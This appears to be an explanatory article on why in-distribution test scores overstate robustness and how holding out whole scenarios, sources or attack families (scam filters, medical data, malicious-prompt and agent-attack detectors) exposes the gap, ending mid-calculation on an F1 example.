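# Why in-distribution test scores overstate robustness, and what holding out whole scenarios shows

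## Why can a held-out test overstate robustness?

A held-out test scores a trained machine-learning model on examples that its developers kept out of the training data. Developers usually divide one collection of examples at random, train the model on the larger part, and test it on the smaller. The test examples therefore come from the same situations as the training examples, and the score shows whether the model can handle new examples from those situations. Many readers also take the score as a measure of how well the model will cope with whatever it encounters in use, and for that purpose it can be far too high.

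Suppose the developers of a scam filter have a few thousand text messages from a handful of schemes (an unpaid parcel fee, a fake job offer, an alert about a bank account), together with genuine messages from couriers, employers and banks. The filter is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category, here "scam" or "genuine". Real scams also cluster into schemes. In *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026) derived 18 recurring schemes from 102,054 reports filed with BBB Scam Tracker, a public reporting site. One of their examples is a text supposedly from a highway toll service, which claims an unpaid toll of $12.51 and demands immediate payment through a link, threatening a fine or a suspended licence. Once a story like that works, scammers reuse it with small changes on other victims and in other regions.

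A *scenario* is a recurring situation that many examples share, such as the unpaid-parcel-fee scam. A *source* is where the examples come from, such as a dataset, hospital, website, code repository or text generator. One source may contain many scenarios, and the same scenario may appear in many sources.

The parcel message is a scam because the sender is not the courier and the link leads to a stranger's payment page. These facts are the evidence. The message also has features that merely tend to occur with scams in this collection, such as a small odd sum, a threat, a shortened link or clumsy grammar. A *cue* is a feature like these, which occurs with the correct answer in some scenarios or sources but does not make that answer correct.

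Test designers can deliberately separate superficial cues, such as tone, from the evidence that a case is a scam. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a benchmark for language models that defend people against social engineering, crosses 20 families of scenario with five states of the trust relationship and three styles of presentation, for 300 cases. One of the five states is legitimate. In the other four, something in the chain of trust has failed, such as when a person lacks the authority they claim. The styles range from openly suspicious to reassuring, and each has 20 legitimate cases and 80 scams, so a classifier that looked only at tone could do no better than one that always answered "scam". Ordinary collections lack this balance. Ma and colleagues found a strong statistical association between scenarios and the persuasion techniques in them, such as urgency or the pose of authority, so a cue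 that works well for one scheme may be rare in another.

A *shortcut* is a decision rule, learned by a model, that relies on a cue. *Generalisation* is answering correctly in new scenarios by using the evidence that makes the answer correct. *Memorisation* is answering a particular item correctly because that item, or a near copy, was in the training data. *Contamination*, the presence of benchmark items or their answers in the training data, makes it possible for a model to memorise a test. Both shortcuts and memorisation inflate scores, but they call for different remedies. Deleting every duplicate from the test does not remove a shortcut, because a shortcut also works on new messages. Distinguishing memorisation from skill requires separate tests. The literature also uses "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans behaviour" for related ideas, and the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious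 Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) offers formal definitions that connect them.

### What a random split measures

A *random split* assigns examples to the training or test set by chance, so any sizeable scenario will almost certainly appear in both. Suppose each message has a 0.2 probability of going to the test set, independently of the others. A scenario of 50 messages is then absent from the training set with probability 0.2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>-35</sup>, and absent from the test set with probability 0.8<sup>50</sup>, or roughly one in 70,000. For a parcel-fee message in the test set, the training set contains about 40 others from the same scenario, with the same story, the same kind of link and quite possibly the same phrases. Collecting more messages from each scenario makes this overlap even more certain.

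The test therefore estimates accuracy on new examples of known scenarios. To write this down, let *f* be the model, *x* a message and *y* its correct label. Let $D_s$ be the distribution of messages and labels within scenario *s*, let $P_{\text{known}}$ be the mix of scenarios in the collection, and let $P_{\text{new}}$ be a mix of scenarios outside it. Then

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{known}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_{\text{known}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_s}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}\big]$$

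$$\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_{\text{new}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_s}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}\big]$$

The term in square brackets is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, so each line is a share of correct answers. The two lines differ only in which scenarios they average over. The *in-distribution score* is the score on test examples from the same scenarios and sources as the training data, and it estimates the upper line. A bigger test set makes that estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the lower line. Error bars don't help either, because they describe the uncertainty in $\text{Acc}_{\text{known}}$, which is the wrong quantity for someone who expects new scams.

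A tester needs a *scenario-level holdout* to estimate the lower line. This is a test on scenarios (or sources) that have no examples in the training data. The *held-out gap* is the in-distribution score minus the score on held-out scenarios or sources.

Even on familiar scenarios, a single score is an average over a particular mix and can hide large differences between them. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) reports 927 correct answers out of 1,026 (90.35%) and breaks them down by type of scam. The models were right on 120 of 121 package-delivery scams but only 67 of 92 online-shop scams (72.83%). A test set with a larger share of online-shop scams would have produced a lower overall score with no change in the models. These figures don't show which types of scam the models had met in training, so they don't measure a held-out gap.

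### Two models and the wrong choice

Suppose the developers have two candidate filters, Model A and Model B, with accuracy figures invented for easy arithmetic. Model A uses the real evidence, which is hard to detect in a short text, and is right 80% of the time in both known and new scenarios. Model B relies on a cue that is a good guide in known scenarios, where the model is right 95% of the time, but worthless in new ones, where it is right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

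On a random split, Model B beats Model A by 15 percentage points. With 1,000 test messages, the standard error is about 0.7 points for Model B and 1.3 for Model A, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the developers ship Model B.

What happens next depends on *q*, the share of incoming messages that belong to new scenarios. Model A stays at 80%. Model B's accuracy is

$$0.95\,(1-q) + 0.50\,q = 0.95 - 0.45\,q$$

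and this equals 0.80 when *q* is one third.

| Share of messages from new scenarios | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 95% |
| One tenth | 80% | 90.5% |
| One third | 80% | 80% |
| One half | 80% | 72.5% |
| All | 80% | 50% |

If the schemes hardly ever change, Model B catches more scams than Model A, and a developer who knew that *q* would stay near one tenth should prefer it. But the random split provides no information about *q* or about how Model B behaves once *q* rises. Model B's held-out gap is 45 points and Model A's is zero, and a developer couldn't infer either figure from the in-distribution scores.

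A model can also do worse than a coin toss in new scenarios, because cues sometimes reverse. A bank that has just blocked a stolen card will send its customer an urgent message, while an investment scammer may write politely for weeks. If the cue is wrong often enough that Model B is right only 20% of the time in new scenarios, the break-even share falls from one third to one fifth.

### New scenarios are not the same as an adversary

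In a field with adversaries, such as scam detection, "robustness" can mean two things that are easy to confuse: handling new scenarios, and holding up against someone who adapts to the model. The calculation above covers only the first, because its new scenarios weren't chosen for Model B's failures on them. A scammer who adapts looks for those failures by rewriting a blocked message until it gets through the filter.

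The mathematics differs accordingly. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, set ordinary accuracy beside a robust accuracy of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert \le \delta}\mathbf{1}\{f(\hat{x})=y\}\Big]$$

where $\hat{x}$ is any altered version of *x* within a budget δ. The minimum inside the brackets means that an example counts as correct only if the model is right on every permitted alteration of it. For the scam filter, the natural counterpart would count a message as caught only if the filter also caught every rewording that left the fraud intact. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Model A might hold its 80% across every new scheme that comes along and still collapse against someone who has found the one phrase that hides the evidence from it.

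*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) distinguishes adversarial robustness from robustness to distribution shift in detectors of malicious prompts. It cites other researchers' work, in which adaptive attacks bypassed twelve published defences, as a test of the former, and uses held-out datasets to study the latter. It treats the two as complementary checks before deployment. A scenario-level holdout tests only for distribution shift, so a good result doesn't show that a model will withstand a determined attacker. However, if a model fails because it relies on one cue, that cue is an obvious thing for an attacker to remove.

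### How the problem came to light

Researchers in image recognition had this argument first. The figures from that period are only of historical interest, because they describe methods that nobody would use today.

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained simple classifiers to identify which of twelve well-known image collections an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. Many of the collections were meant to represent the visual world at large, so the classifiers should have done little better than guessing. The best one was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. When the images were cropped to show only cars, a classifier still reached 61% on five collections, against 20% for guessing. One collection tended to show cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

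They then trained object recognisers on one collection and tested them on others. For finding images with cars, the average score was 53.4% when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5% when they did not. (The score is average precision, which rewards a model for ranking the right images above the wrong ones.) However, a recogniser of people trained on ImageNet, one of the collections, scored 20.7% on ImageNet and 33.9% on average on the others, mostly because two of them were very easy. The gap between same-collection and held-out scores therefore reflects the difficulty of the test as well as any failure to transfer.

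Torralba and Efros suspected several causes, and most of them also apply to scam messages. Collectors select certain kinds of material, photographers (or writers) produce it in habitual ways, and labellers draw the borders of a category differently. They thought the most neglected cause was the negative set, the examples of what falls outside the category. When they tested car and person detectors against "not a car" and "not a person" images pooled from all the collections, performance on three popular datasets fell by about 20%. In the scam filter, the negatives are the genuine messages. A filter trained with only courier notices as negatives learns little about what other genuine messages look like.

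In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped such failures from vision, language and game-playing as shortcut learning. They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Their toy example is a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. All three get excellent scores on a randomly held-out test set, so the test can't distinguish between them. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects around, the accuracy of a standard fully connected network fell to chance, which showed that it had learned to classify by position.

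Nothing in the training images favoured shape over position, so they gave no indication that people wanted the network to use shape. When several rules fit the training images, something else must determine which one the network learns.

### Why training favours cues

In the scenarios that the developers collected, the cue is right 95% of the time, and the evidence, as far as a model can read it, is right 80% of the time. Training rewards correct answers on the training data, so a training procedure that worked perfectly would pick the cue. Model B's result can therefore be explained without any flaw in the network.

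Networks can rely on a cue even when the evidence predicts the labels better on the training data. Shah and colleagues built datasets in which they controlled how well each feature predicted the label and how complicated a rule it required. One simple feature separated the classes with a single threshold, but noise limited its accuracy to 95%. The other features predicted the label perfectly, but the two classes alternated in seven bands along each of them, so a rule needed several thresholds. Networks of six different sizes, trained on all the features together, scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on the test set. When Shah and colleagues scrambled the simple feature, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, even though the perfect features were unchanged. The networks had learned the simple feature and ignored the rest. They were able to learn the perfect features, since they reached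 100% when the researchers removed the simple feature and trained them again with the same amount of data.

This tendency to settle on the simplest workable rule is called *simplicity bias*. It also appeared when Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half predicted the label. Four standard image networks scored 100% using only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. On a random split, these models would look flawless. The researchers also computed a small disturbance designed to fool another of the four, DenseNet121, and found that 99.3% of it fell on the digit, so the cue that fails in a new setting can also be the easiest one for an adversary to attack.

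This may not fully carry over to a real scam filter. Shah and colleagues offered the wider claim as a conjecture. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the early demonstrations relied on semi-synthetic data because the field had no general definition of a "feature". They supplied a definition and a proof, but only for networks with a single hidden layer, which are much simpler than a large language model. As *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) acknowledges, the bias is also useful most of the time, and a preference for simple rules is one of the standard explanations of why neural networks generalise at all.

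*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes two properties that make a model likely to rely on a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily the model can extract the feature from the input. In the scam filter, a shortened link is highly available because it appears in the text as a recognisable string. Whether the sender is really the courier is much less available, because a model has to infer it from the address, the request and some knowledge of how couriers work.

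Hermann and colleagues then varied the two quantities separately. They gave the evidence (the "core" feature) a predictivity of 0.9, gave the cue an equal or lower predictivity, and made the cue more available by amplifying its signal in the input. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the cue even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it, but a single hidden layer of the usual nonlinear units was enough to produce it. In a version with pictures, the cue was a coloured circle and the core feature was a coloured square. Making the circle larger was enough to make ResNet-18, an image network, rely more on the circle, although the square was more predictive.

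When a cue and the evidence go together in the training data, a statistically ideal classifier will use the cue to some extent, because it carries real information. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the cue than the ideal classifier did, and called only that excess shortcut bias. By this standard, much of Model B's behaviour is a correct response to training data that does not resemble the traffic, rather than bias.

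*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes this process in language models during training. Any of several features, such as a familiar phrase, a sentence template, a style or a topic, is often enough to predict a piece of text. Once the model learns one of them, its predictions improve and the loss, the quantity that training reduces, drops. The model may not yet have learned the features that require reasoning, but there is now less error to push it towards them. A scam filter that has learned "small fee plus link" already classifies most of its training messages correctly, so only the few it gets wrong push it to learn anything else. As a remedy, the paper proposes showing the model the difficult examples more often.

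More data may not make a model more robust. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains why by treating learning as a search for the shortest total description of the data, which consists of the rule plus whatever the rule fails to predict. A more complicated rule takes more bits to state, so it shortens the total only if it predicts better. If it takes *C* extra bits to state and saves *d* bits per example, it becomes worthwhile after roughly *C*/*d* examples. More data can therefore move a model from a crude cue to subtler evidence, provided that the evidence predicts better in the training data. The paper also identifies the opposite regime, in which limiting the data keeps a model from learning complex cues that are unreliable outside the training environment.

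In the running example, the cue predicts better than the evidence in the known scenarios, and ten times as many messages from the same schemes would only confirm that pattern. Messages from other schemes might help by lowering the cue's accuracy in training. Geirhos and colleagues reached a similar view from the history of image recognition, where datasets had grown by orders of magnitude but still contained opportunities for shortcuts.

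### When the source gives away the answer

Developers create one kind of cue themselves when they assemble a dataset. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from a number of hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals outside its training data. It had learned to recognise the hospital system, for instance from a metal token on the scans. Because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, the model could predict it reasonably well by identifying the hospital, while learning very little about lungs.

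How good such a prediction can be is easy to work out. If source *k* supplies a share $w_k$ of the examples, and a fraction $p_k$ of those are positive, then a model that recognises the source and always gives that source's more common answer has an accuracy of

$$\sum_k w_k \max(p_k,\, 1-p_k)$$

Suppose a test set comes from two sources of equal size, one 90% positive and the other 10% positive. A classifier that only recognises the source and predicts its more common label scores 90%. If every example from a source has the same label, the same classifier scores 100%.

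Collections with single-label sources are common because teams often get scam and genuine messages from different places. A team might take scam messages from a site where people report them and genuine messages from the phones of its own staff. Everything that distinguishes the two sources, including message length, date, currency and how the text was copied, then predicts the label. Judging by Name That Dataset, a model will probably find these differences. *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models* (Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan, 2026) uses six public email corpora, including one of "Nigerian fraud" letters and one from the company Enron. It lists learning from such artefacts, and failure to carry over from one corpus to another, among the weaknesses of phishing detectors.

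Fomin's study gives an example with current language models. It uses a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. Malicious prompts include jailbreaks, which try to get a model to break its safety rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material such as an email the model is processing. Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only harmless ones, and six are mixed. A probe could therefore score well by learning that text laid out like one jailbreak collection is malicious and text that looks like an Enron email is not. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so the information needed for this shortcut is available.

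Fomin reports the results as *AUC*, the chance that the probe ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, the AUC was 0.996 on random splits and 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide. Developers would normally report scores on those official test sets as held-out results, but the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. Fomin then used *leave-one-dataset-out*, which tests the probe on each dataset in turn after training it on all the others. The AUC was 0.912. This means the probe ranked the harmless prompt above the malicious one about 88 times in 1,000 on datasets new to it, compared with about 4 times in 1,000 under random splits.

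An AUC averages over all possible thresholds, but a deployed filter uses only one. The AUC therefore leaves out a number that matters to users, the *false positive rate* at that threshold, which is the share of harmless examples the filter flags. If a probe has learned what "harmless" looks like from five particular sources, it may flag a harmless message in an unfamiliar format.

Single-label datasets make the shortcut trivial, but removing them would not have closed Fomin's gap between random splits and leave-one-dataset-out. Five of the six mixed datasets had a reasonable balance of malicious and harmless prompts. Fomin excluded the sixth, which was 95.3% malicious, from this comparison. The gap on those five was 12.5 percentage points, compared with 8.4 overall. The overall gap is smaller partly because the harmless-only datasets are so easy that the probe does well on them under either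 protocol. The rest of the explanation is that a dataset's malicious prompts can differ from those in other datasets even when it contains both labels.

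## How is a whole scenario or source held out?

A random split divides messages, whereas a scenario-level holdout divides scenarios, so that every message from one scheme lands on the same side. The division itself takes a line or two of code. The decisions around it determine whether the score means anything. For the scam filter, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the unit that will be new when the filter is in use. It may be a scenario, a source, a person, a family of attacks or a period of time.
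2. Label every message with its unit, including the genuine ones. Real delivery notices belong with the parcel-fee scam that imitates them.
3. Search for near-duplicates across units, then delete them or merge the units that share them.
4. Set one unit aside and train the filter on the rest.
5. Make every other choice without that unit too, such as the model's settings, its input features and when to stop training.
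6. Fix the threshold for flagging a message, again without the unit, and only then score the unit's messages.
7. Repeat for the other units. Report the score on each one, the mean and the worst.

### Choosing the unit

Phones and wearable sensors record each patient many times, so medical researchers can split the data by record or by patient. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) imagined a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If each person contributes ten records and the researchers split by record, the training data will contain other records from the people in the test set. The model then scores 100% by recognising each person, but its accuracy is roughly 50% on people whose records were all kept out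 of training.

Saeb and colleagues then compared the two splits on real recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs. Splitting by record gave an error of about 2%, even with data from only two people. Splitting by person gave an error of 27% with two people and between 7% and 9% with 30. To check which estimate was more accurate, they also simulated a diagnosis task in which they could generate new patients and measure the true error. The estimate from splitting by person was much closer to the true error.

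They also reviewed 62 studies that used such devices to predict clinical outcomes, and found that 28 had split by record. Among the 47 studies with usable accuracy figures, the median error was 5.6% for splits by record and 13% for splits by patient. These were different studies of different conditions, so the difference doesn't measure how much any one model's error rises on held-out patients. A more recent review, *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, describes two studies that still split by record, pooling everyone's observations and dividing them at random.

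Splitting within patients is correct for a clinic that wants to predict next month's symptoms for patients it already monitors. It should train on each patient's earlier records and test on later ones. If the model will be used at another clinic, whole clinics should be held out. Similarly, a developer who expects new scam schemes should hold out scenarios, and one who plans to move the filter to another phone network should hold out sources.

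Holding out one kind of unit shows little about how a detector handles another. Fomin points out that the developers of TaskTracker, an earlier detector of prompt injections, tested it on types of attack that were absent from its training data but came from the same datasets, so their test couldn't reveal whether it relied on cues tied to a dataset. For detectors of synthetic images, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, define a test environment by image generator, subject matter, file processing and capture method. A new generator tests whether the detector depends on traces of the old ones, and new subject matter tests whether it uses content as a shortcut.

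Ecologists have the same problem when they model where species live. Neighbouring sites have similar climates and similar wildlife, so a model can use climate as a stand-in for location and do well on a random split even where climate has no effect on the species. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, recommended holding out blocks of space, time, social groups or related species. They also warned that holding out a block can remove a whole range of conditions from the training data. If the held-out region contains all the hottest sites, the model has to extrapolate to temperatures it never saw, which may be harder than anything it will face in use. Cases like this are the basis for the objection that such holdouts are too pessimistic. But *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of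 spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025) checked several ways of splitting against independent data from later years and found that random splits overstated AUC by up to 0.16.

### Keeping the unit out of every decision

Scenarios or sources with different names may still overlap. Fomin began with 18 datasets but merged two of them, Gandalf and Mosscap, because both used the same system prompts about protecting a password. If they had stayed separate, holding out one would have left its system prompts in the training data through the other. Scam collections carry a similar risk, since two reporting sites may receive the same text message from different victims.

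Information from a held-out dataset can also leak, less visibly, through tuning. A probe uses a language model's activations at a particular layer and position in the text, which someone has to choose. On HarmBench, one of Fomin's held-out datasets, accuracy was 43% at the standard position and 65% at another. On a dataset of email attacks, it was 71% at the standard position and 29% at the other. A tester who picked the better position for each dataset after seeing the results would report 65% and 71%, but nobody could choose that way for data they had not yet seen. Fomin reported results at one default position throughout.

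The remedy is to tune inside the training data. With 20 scenarios, the tester sets one aside, compares settings by holding out each of the other 19 in turn, and tests on the twentieth only at the end. Statisticians call this nested cross-validation. It is uncommon in at least some fields. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a systematic review, found it in 7.11% of studies. The comparison of settings should also hold out whole scenarios. If the tester tunes on a random split of the 19, they will pick the settings that best exploit the cue, and the final test will measure the failure of a model that a better procedure would not have chosen.

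Fomin traces leave-one-group-out testing to research on domain generalisation, which studies how models cope with new settings, and in particular to two works from 2021. Koh and colleagues built WILDS, a collection of datasets split by real units such as hospitals and wildlife cameras, and found that models trained in the ordinary way did much worse on the held-out units. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare methods designed for such shifts. They argued that a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings without the test domain. When they compared methods under common rules, carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods. Some of the reported progress therefore probably came from differences in how researchers tuned and tested their models.

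The threshold in step 6 needs the same discipline, because a good AUC doesn't guarantee good results at the threshold in use. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three ordinary typing errors to each message and retested a probe for malicious prompts. AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. A new scenario can shift scores in the same way, although this test didn't include one.

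### Four ways to divide the data

In *leave-one-group-out*, each scenario takes a turn as the test set. With *K* scenarios, let $D_k$ be the messages from scenario *k*, $f_{-k}$ the model trained on all the others, and *M* the measure of performance. Then

$$\text{Score}_k = M(f_{-k},\, D_k), \qquad \text{Mean} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{Score}_k, \qquad \text{Worst} = \min_k \text{Score}_k$$

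Leave-one-dataset-out uses the same formula, with datasets as the groups. The mean estimates how well the training procedure, given *K* − 1 scenarios, does on one more scenario of a similar kind. It is an average over *K* slightly different models, and the developers ship another model, trained on all *K* scenarios.

*Grouped k-fold* saves computing time by holding out several scenarios at once. With twenty scenarios in five folds of four, the tester trains five models instead of twenty. Each model then learns from 16 scenarios rather than 19, which can make the estimate somewhat pessimistic. In Saeb and colleagues' activity data, the error was 9% when the models trained on 15 of the 30 people and 7% when they trained on 29. The tester can also put related schemes in the same fold, so that the filter isn't tested on fake parcel fees after training on fake toll charges.

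A *fixed set of held-out families* needs only one training run, and everyone who uses it can compare results directly. It estimates performance only on those families. It also becomes less useful over time, because developers who repeatedly see their scores on the same families will gradually choose models that do well on them.

A *time split* trains the filter on everything before a date and tests it on what came after. Most developers want to know how the filter will do next month, and this test comes closest to measuring that. The later messages contain old and new schemes in their natural proportions, so the result already reflects the share of new scenarios in that period, which is the *q* of the earlier calculation. But the result doesn't separate the effect of new schemes from the effect of a change in the mix of old ones, and one date gives only one observation of how the world changes.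 *Forward-chaining* moves the date forward and repeats the test to get more observations.

### Groups with only one label

An AUC compares positive examples with negative ones, so a group that contains only scams has no AUC. Single-label groups are common in practice, including eleven of Fomin's 17 datasets. At a fixed threshold, a tester can still report the share of scams caught in a scam-only group, and the false positive rate in a group of only genuine messages.

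Many researchers instead pool the predictions from all the held-out groups and compute a single AUC. Let $a_i$ be the share of all positives that come from group *i*, $b_j$ the share of all negatives that come from group *j*, and $A_{ij}$ the chance that a positive from *i* scores higher than a negative from *j*. Then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, A_{ij}$$

Only the terms with *i* = *j* compare messages from the same group. With 20 balanced groups of equal size, those terms carry 5% of the weight. Each group's scores come from the model trained without that group, so the other 95% compares scores from two different models, which need not be on the same scale.

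For example, one model might give a scam 0.9 and a genuine message 0.6, while another, tested on a different scenario, gives a scam 0.5 and a genuine message 0.2. Each model ranks its own pair correctly, so each has an AUC of 1. Pooling the scores puts the second scam below the first genuine message, so one of the four scam-genuine comparisons is wrong and the AUC is 0.75.

Pooling datasets can also inflate a model's AUC. Every model gives low scores to a collection of harmless prompts that look nothing like attacks. Each malicious prompt that scores higher than these raises the pooled AUC, even if it comes from a dataset where the detector can't distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones at all.

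*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) compares each dataset's malicious prompts with one shared pool of harmless ones. With Llama as the underlying model, AUCs ranged from 0.800 to 0.983 across nine datasets. The paper reports that the models for different folds are offset from one another, so it relies on changes within a dataset rather than on the absolute figures. For example, adding a short instruction about intent after the prompt raised the AUC of the lowest-scoring dataset from 0.800 to 0.909.

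### How much 10,000 messages are worth

The filter tends to catch or miss messages from the same scenario together. If it misses one fake job offer, it will probably miss others, so a second message from the same scenario adds less information than a message from a new scenario.

To measure this, take *K* scenarios with *m* messages each. Score each message 1 if the filter is right and 0 if it is wrong, let σ² be the variance of that score, and let ρ be the correlation between two messages from the same scenario. The number of correct answers within a scenario has variance $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$. If scenarios are independent of one another, the overall accuracy has variance

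$$\frac{\sigma^2}{Km}\,\big[\,1 + (m-1)\rho\,\big]$$

The fraction in front is the usual formula for independent messages. The term in brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. For 10,000 messages in 20 scenarios of 500, with a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9. The *effective sample size* is 10,000 / 50.9, or about 196 independent messages.

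Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the margin of error much larger. For a filter with 90% accuracy overall, that correlation means accuracy varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points, which is not extreme. The usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of ±0.6 points, while the corrected formula gives ±4.2.

| Scenarios × messages in each | Total messages | Design effect | Effective sample size |
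|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 500 | 10,000 | 50.9 | 196 |
| 20 × 5,000 | 100,000 | 500.9 | 200 |
| 40 × 250 | 10,000 | 25.9 | 386 |
| 200 × 50 | 10,000 | 5.9 | 1,695 |

Doubling the number of schemes nearly doubles the effective sample size, but collecting ten times as many messages from the same schemes barely increases it, because it cannot exceed *K*/ρ, which is 200 here.

Real scenarios differ in size, and no such simple formula exists for an AUC, so testers often use a *cluster bootstrap*. They draw 20 scenarios at random from the 20 they have, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They keep all the messages from each scenario drawn and compute the score. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and take the standard deviation of the scores as the standard error. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws single messages, would give roughly the misleading ±0.6. The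 cluster bootstrap still tends to understate the uncertainty when there are few clusters, and it can't account for kinds of scheme missing from the collection.

Noise also affects the worst score in step 7. Jia and colleagues argue that developers should judge a detector by its weakest relevant environment, which makes sense when an adversary can choose the environment. But the lowest of many scores is usually low partly by chance. If a filter were exactly 90% accurate on all 20 scenarios and each had 50 test messages, the lowest observed score would average about 81.5%. A tester should report the margin of error for the worst scenario and, where possible, collect more messages from it before drawing conclusions.

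### Leaving out a family of attacks

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, ran both kinds of test on the same collection of 4,047 agent sessions. Agents are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. The researchers built detectors that use records of a finished session to predict whether an attack took place. The application record contains the user's prompt, the agent's transcript and the descriptions of its tools. The kernel record lists the requests that the tools' processes made to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

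The in-distribution score comes from five ordinary folds, with every type of attack in both training and test. For the held-out score, the attacks are grouped into seven families, and each of seven folds leaves one family out of training entirely. Each fold also leaves out the harmless sessions from the hosts (tools or tool servers) on which those attacks ran. Harmless and malicious test sessions therefore share hosts, so a detector gains little by recognising the host. The table shows AUC for some of the detectors.

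| Detector | Records used | Five ordinary folds | Seven held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | Both | 0.988 ± 0.004 | 0.850 ± 0.059 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Both | 0.984 ± 0.006 | 0.791 ± 0.064 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Kernel only | 0.977 ± 0.008 | 0.922 ± 0.035 |
| Qwen3-235B, not fine-tuned | Both | 0.847 ± 0.025 | 0.829 ± 0.049 |

A developer relying on the ordinary folds would give Llama both records, because that raises the score by 0.007. On unseen families, the same choice lowers the score by 0.131. This is the same mistake as in the choice between Model A and Model B, but with real detectors.

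Qwen3-235B's results help show whether the held-out families were simply harder, because King and colleagues didn't train it on the collection. They only put 14 labelled examples in its prompt, none from the held-out family. It lost just 0.018, which suggests that most of XGBoost's fall came from losing the relevant training data. But the smaller Qwen3-32B, used in the same way, lost 0.108, so the evidence is mixed.

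The margins come from a cluster bootstrap with 1,000 resamples, which keeps together sessions that share an attack design or, for harmless sessions, a host. Each margin is the average standard error of a single fold. The resampling is within each family, so the margins don't measure how an eighth family might differ from these seven. Each family counts equally in the mean, although the number of malicious sessions per family ranges from 35 to 508.

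King and colleagues also held out the agent and its software. They recorded 592 sessions with a different agent and different software, using attack families that were already in the training data. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, had scored 0.874 on unseen families with both records, but only 0.662 ± 0.172 on the new software. They traced the fall mainly to one feature, a count of temporary-file paths. The count was above zero in every original session, because the original agent's software always wrote such files, but it was zero in 57% of the new sessions. Holding out attack families could not have exposed this problem, because all seven families came from the same software.

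### Training on one phase and testing on the next

Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, split their data by phase. The data come from a public challenge in which participants tried to manipulate an email assistant, with 370,724 submissions in Phase 1 and 90,916 in Phase 2. One task was to predict from a submission's text whether it had got past the assistant's defences. They measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are true positives) and recall (the share of positives that are flagged).

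F1 was 0.821 on a random split. Training on Phase 1 and testing on Phase 2 with the Phase 1 threshold gave an F1 of 0.457. The best possible threshold for Phase 2 would have given 0.654, but finding it requires the Phase 2 labels.

It is tempting to conclude that a new threshold would repair about half the damage. But 48.5% of Phase 2 submissions got past the defences, and a detector that said "yes" to everything would have a precision of 0.485 and a recall of 1. Its F1 would be

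$$\frac{2 \times 0.485}{1 + 0.485} \approx 0.653$$

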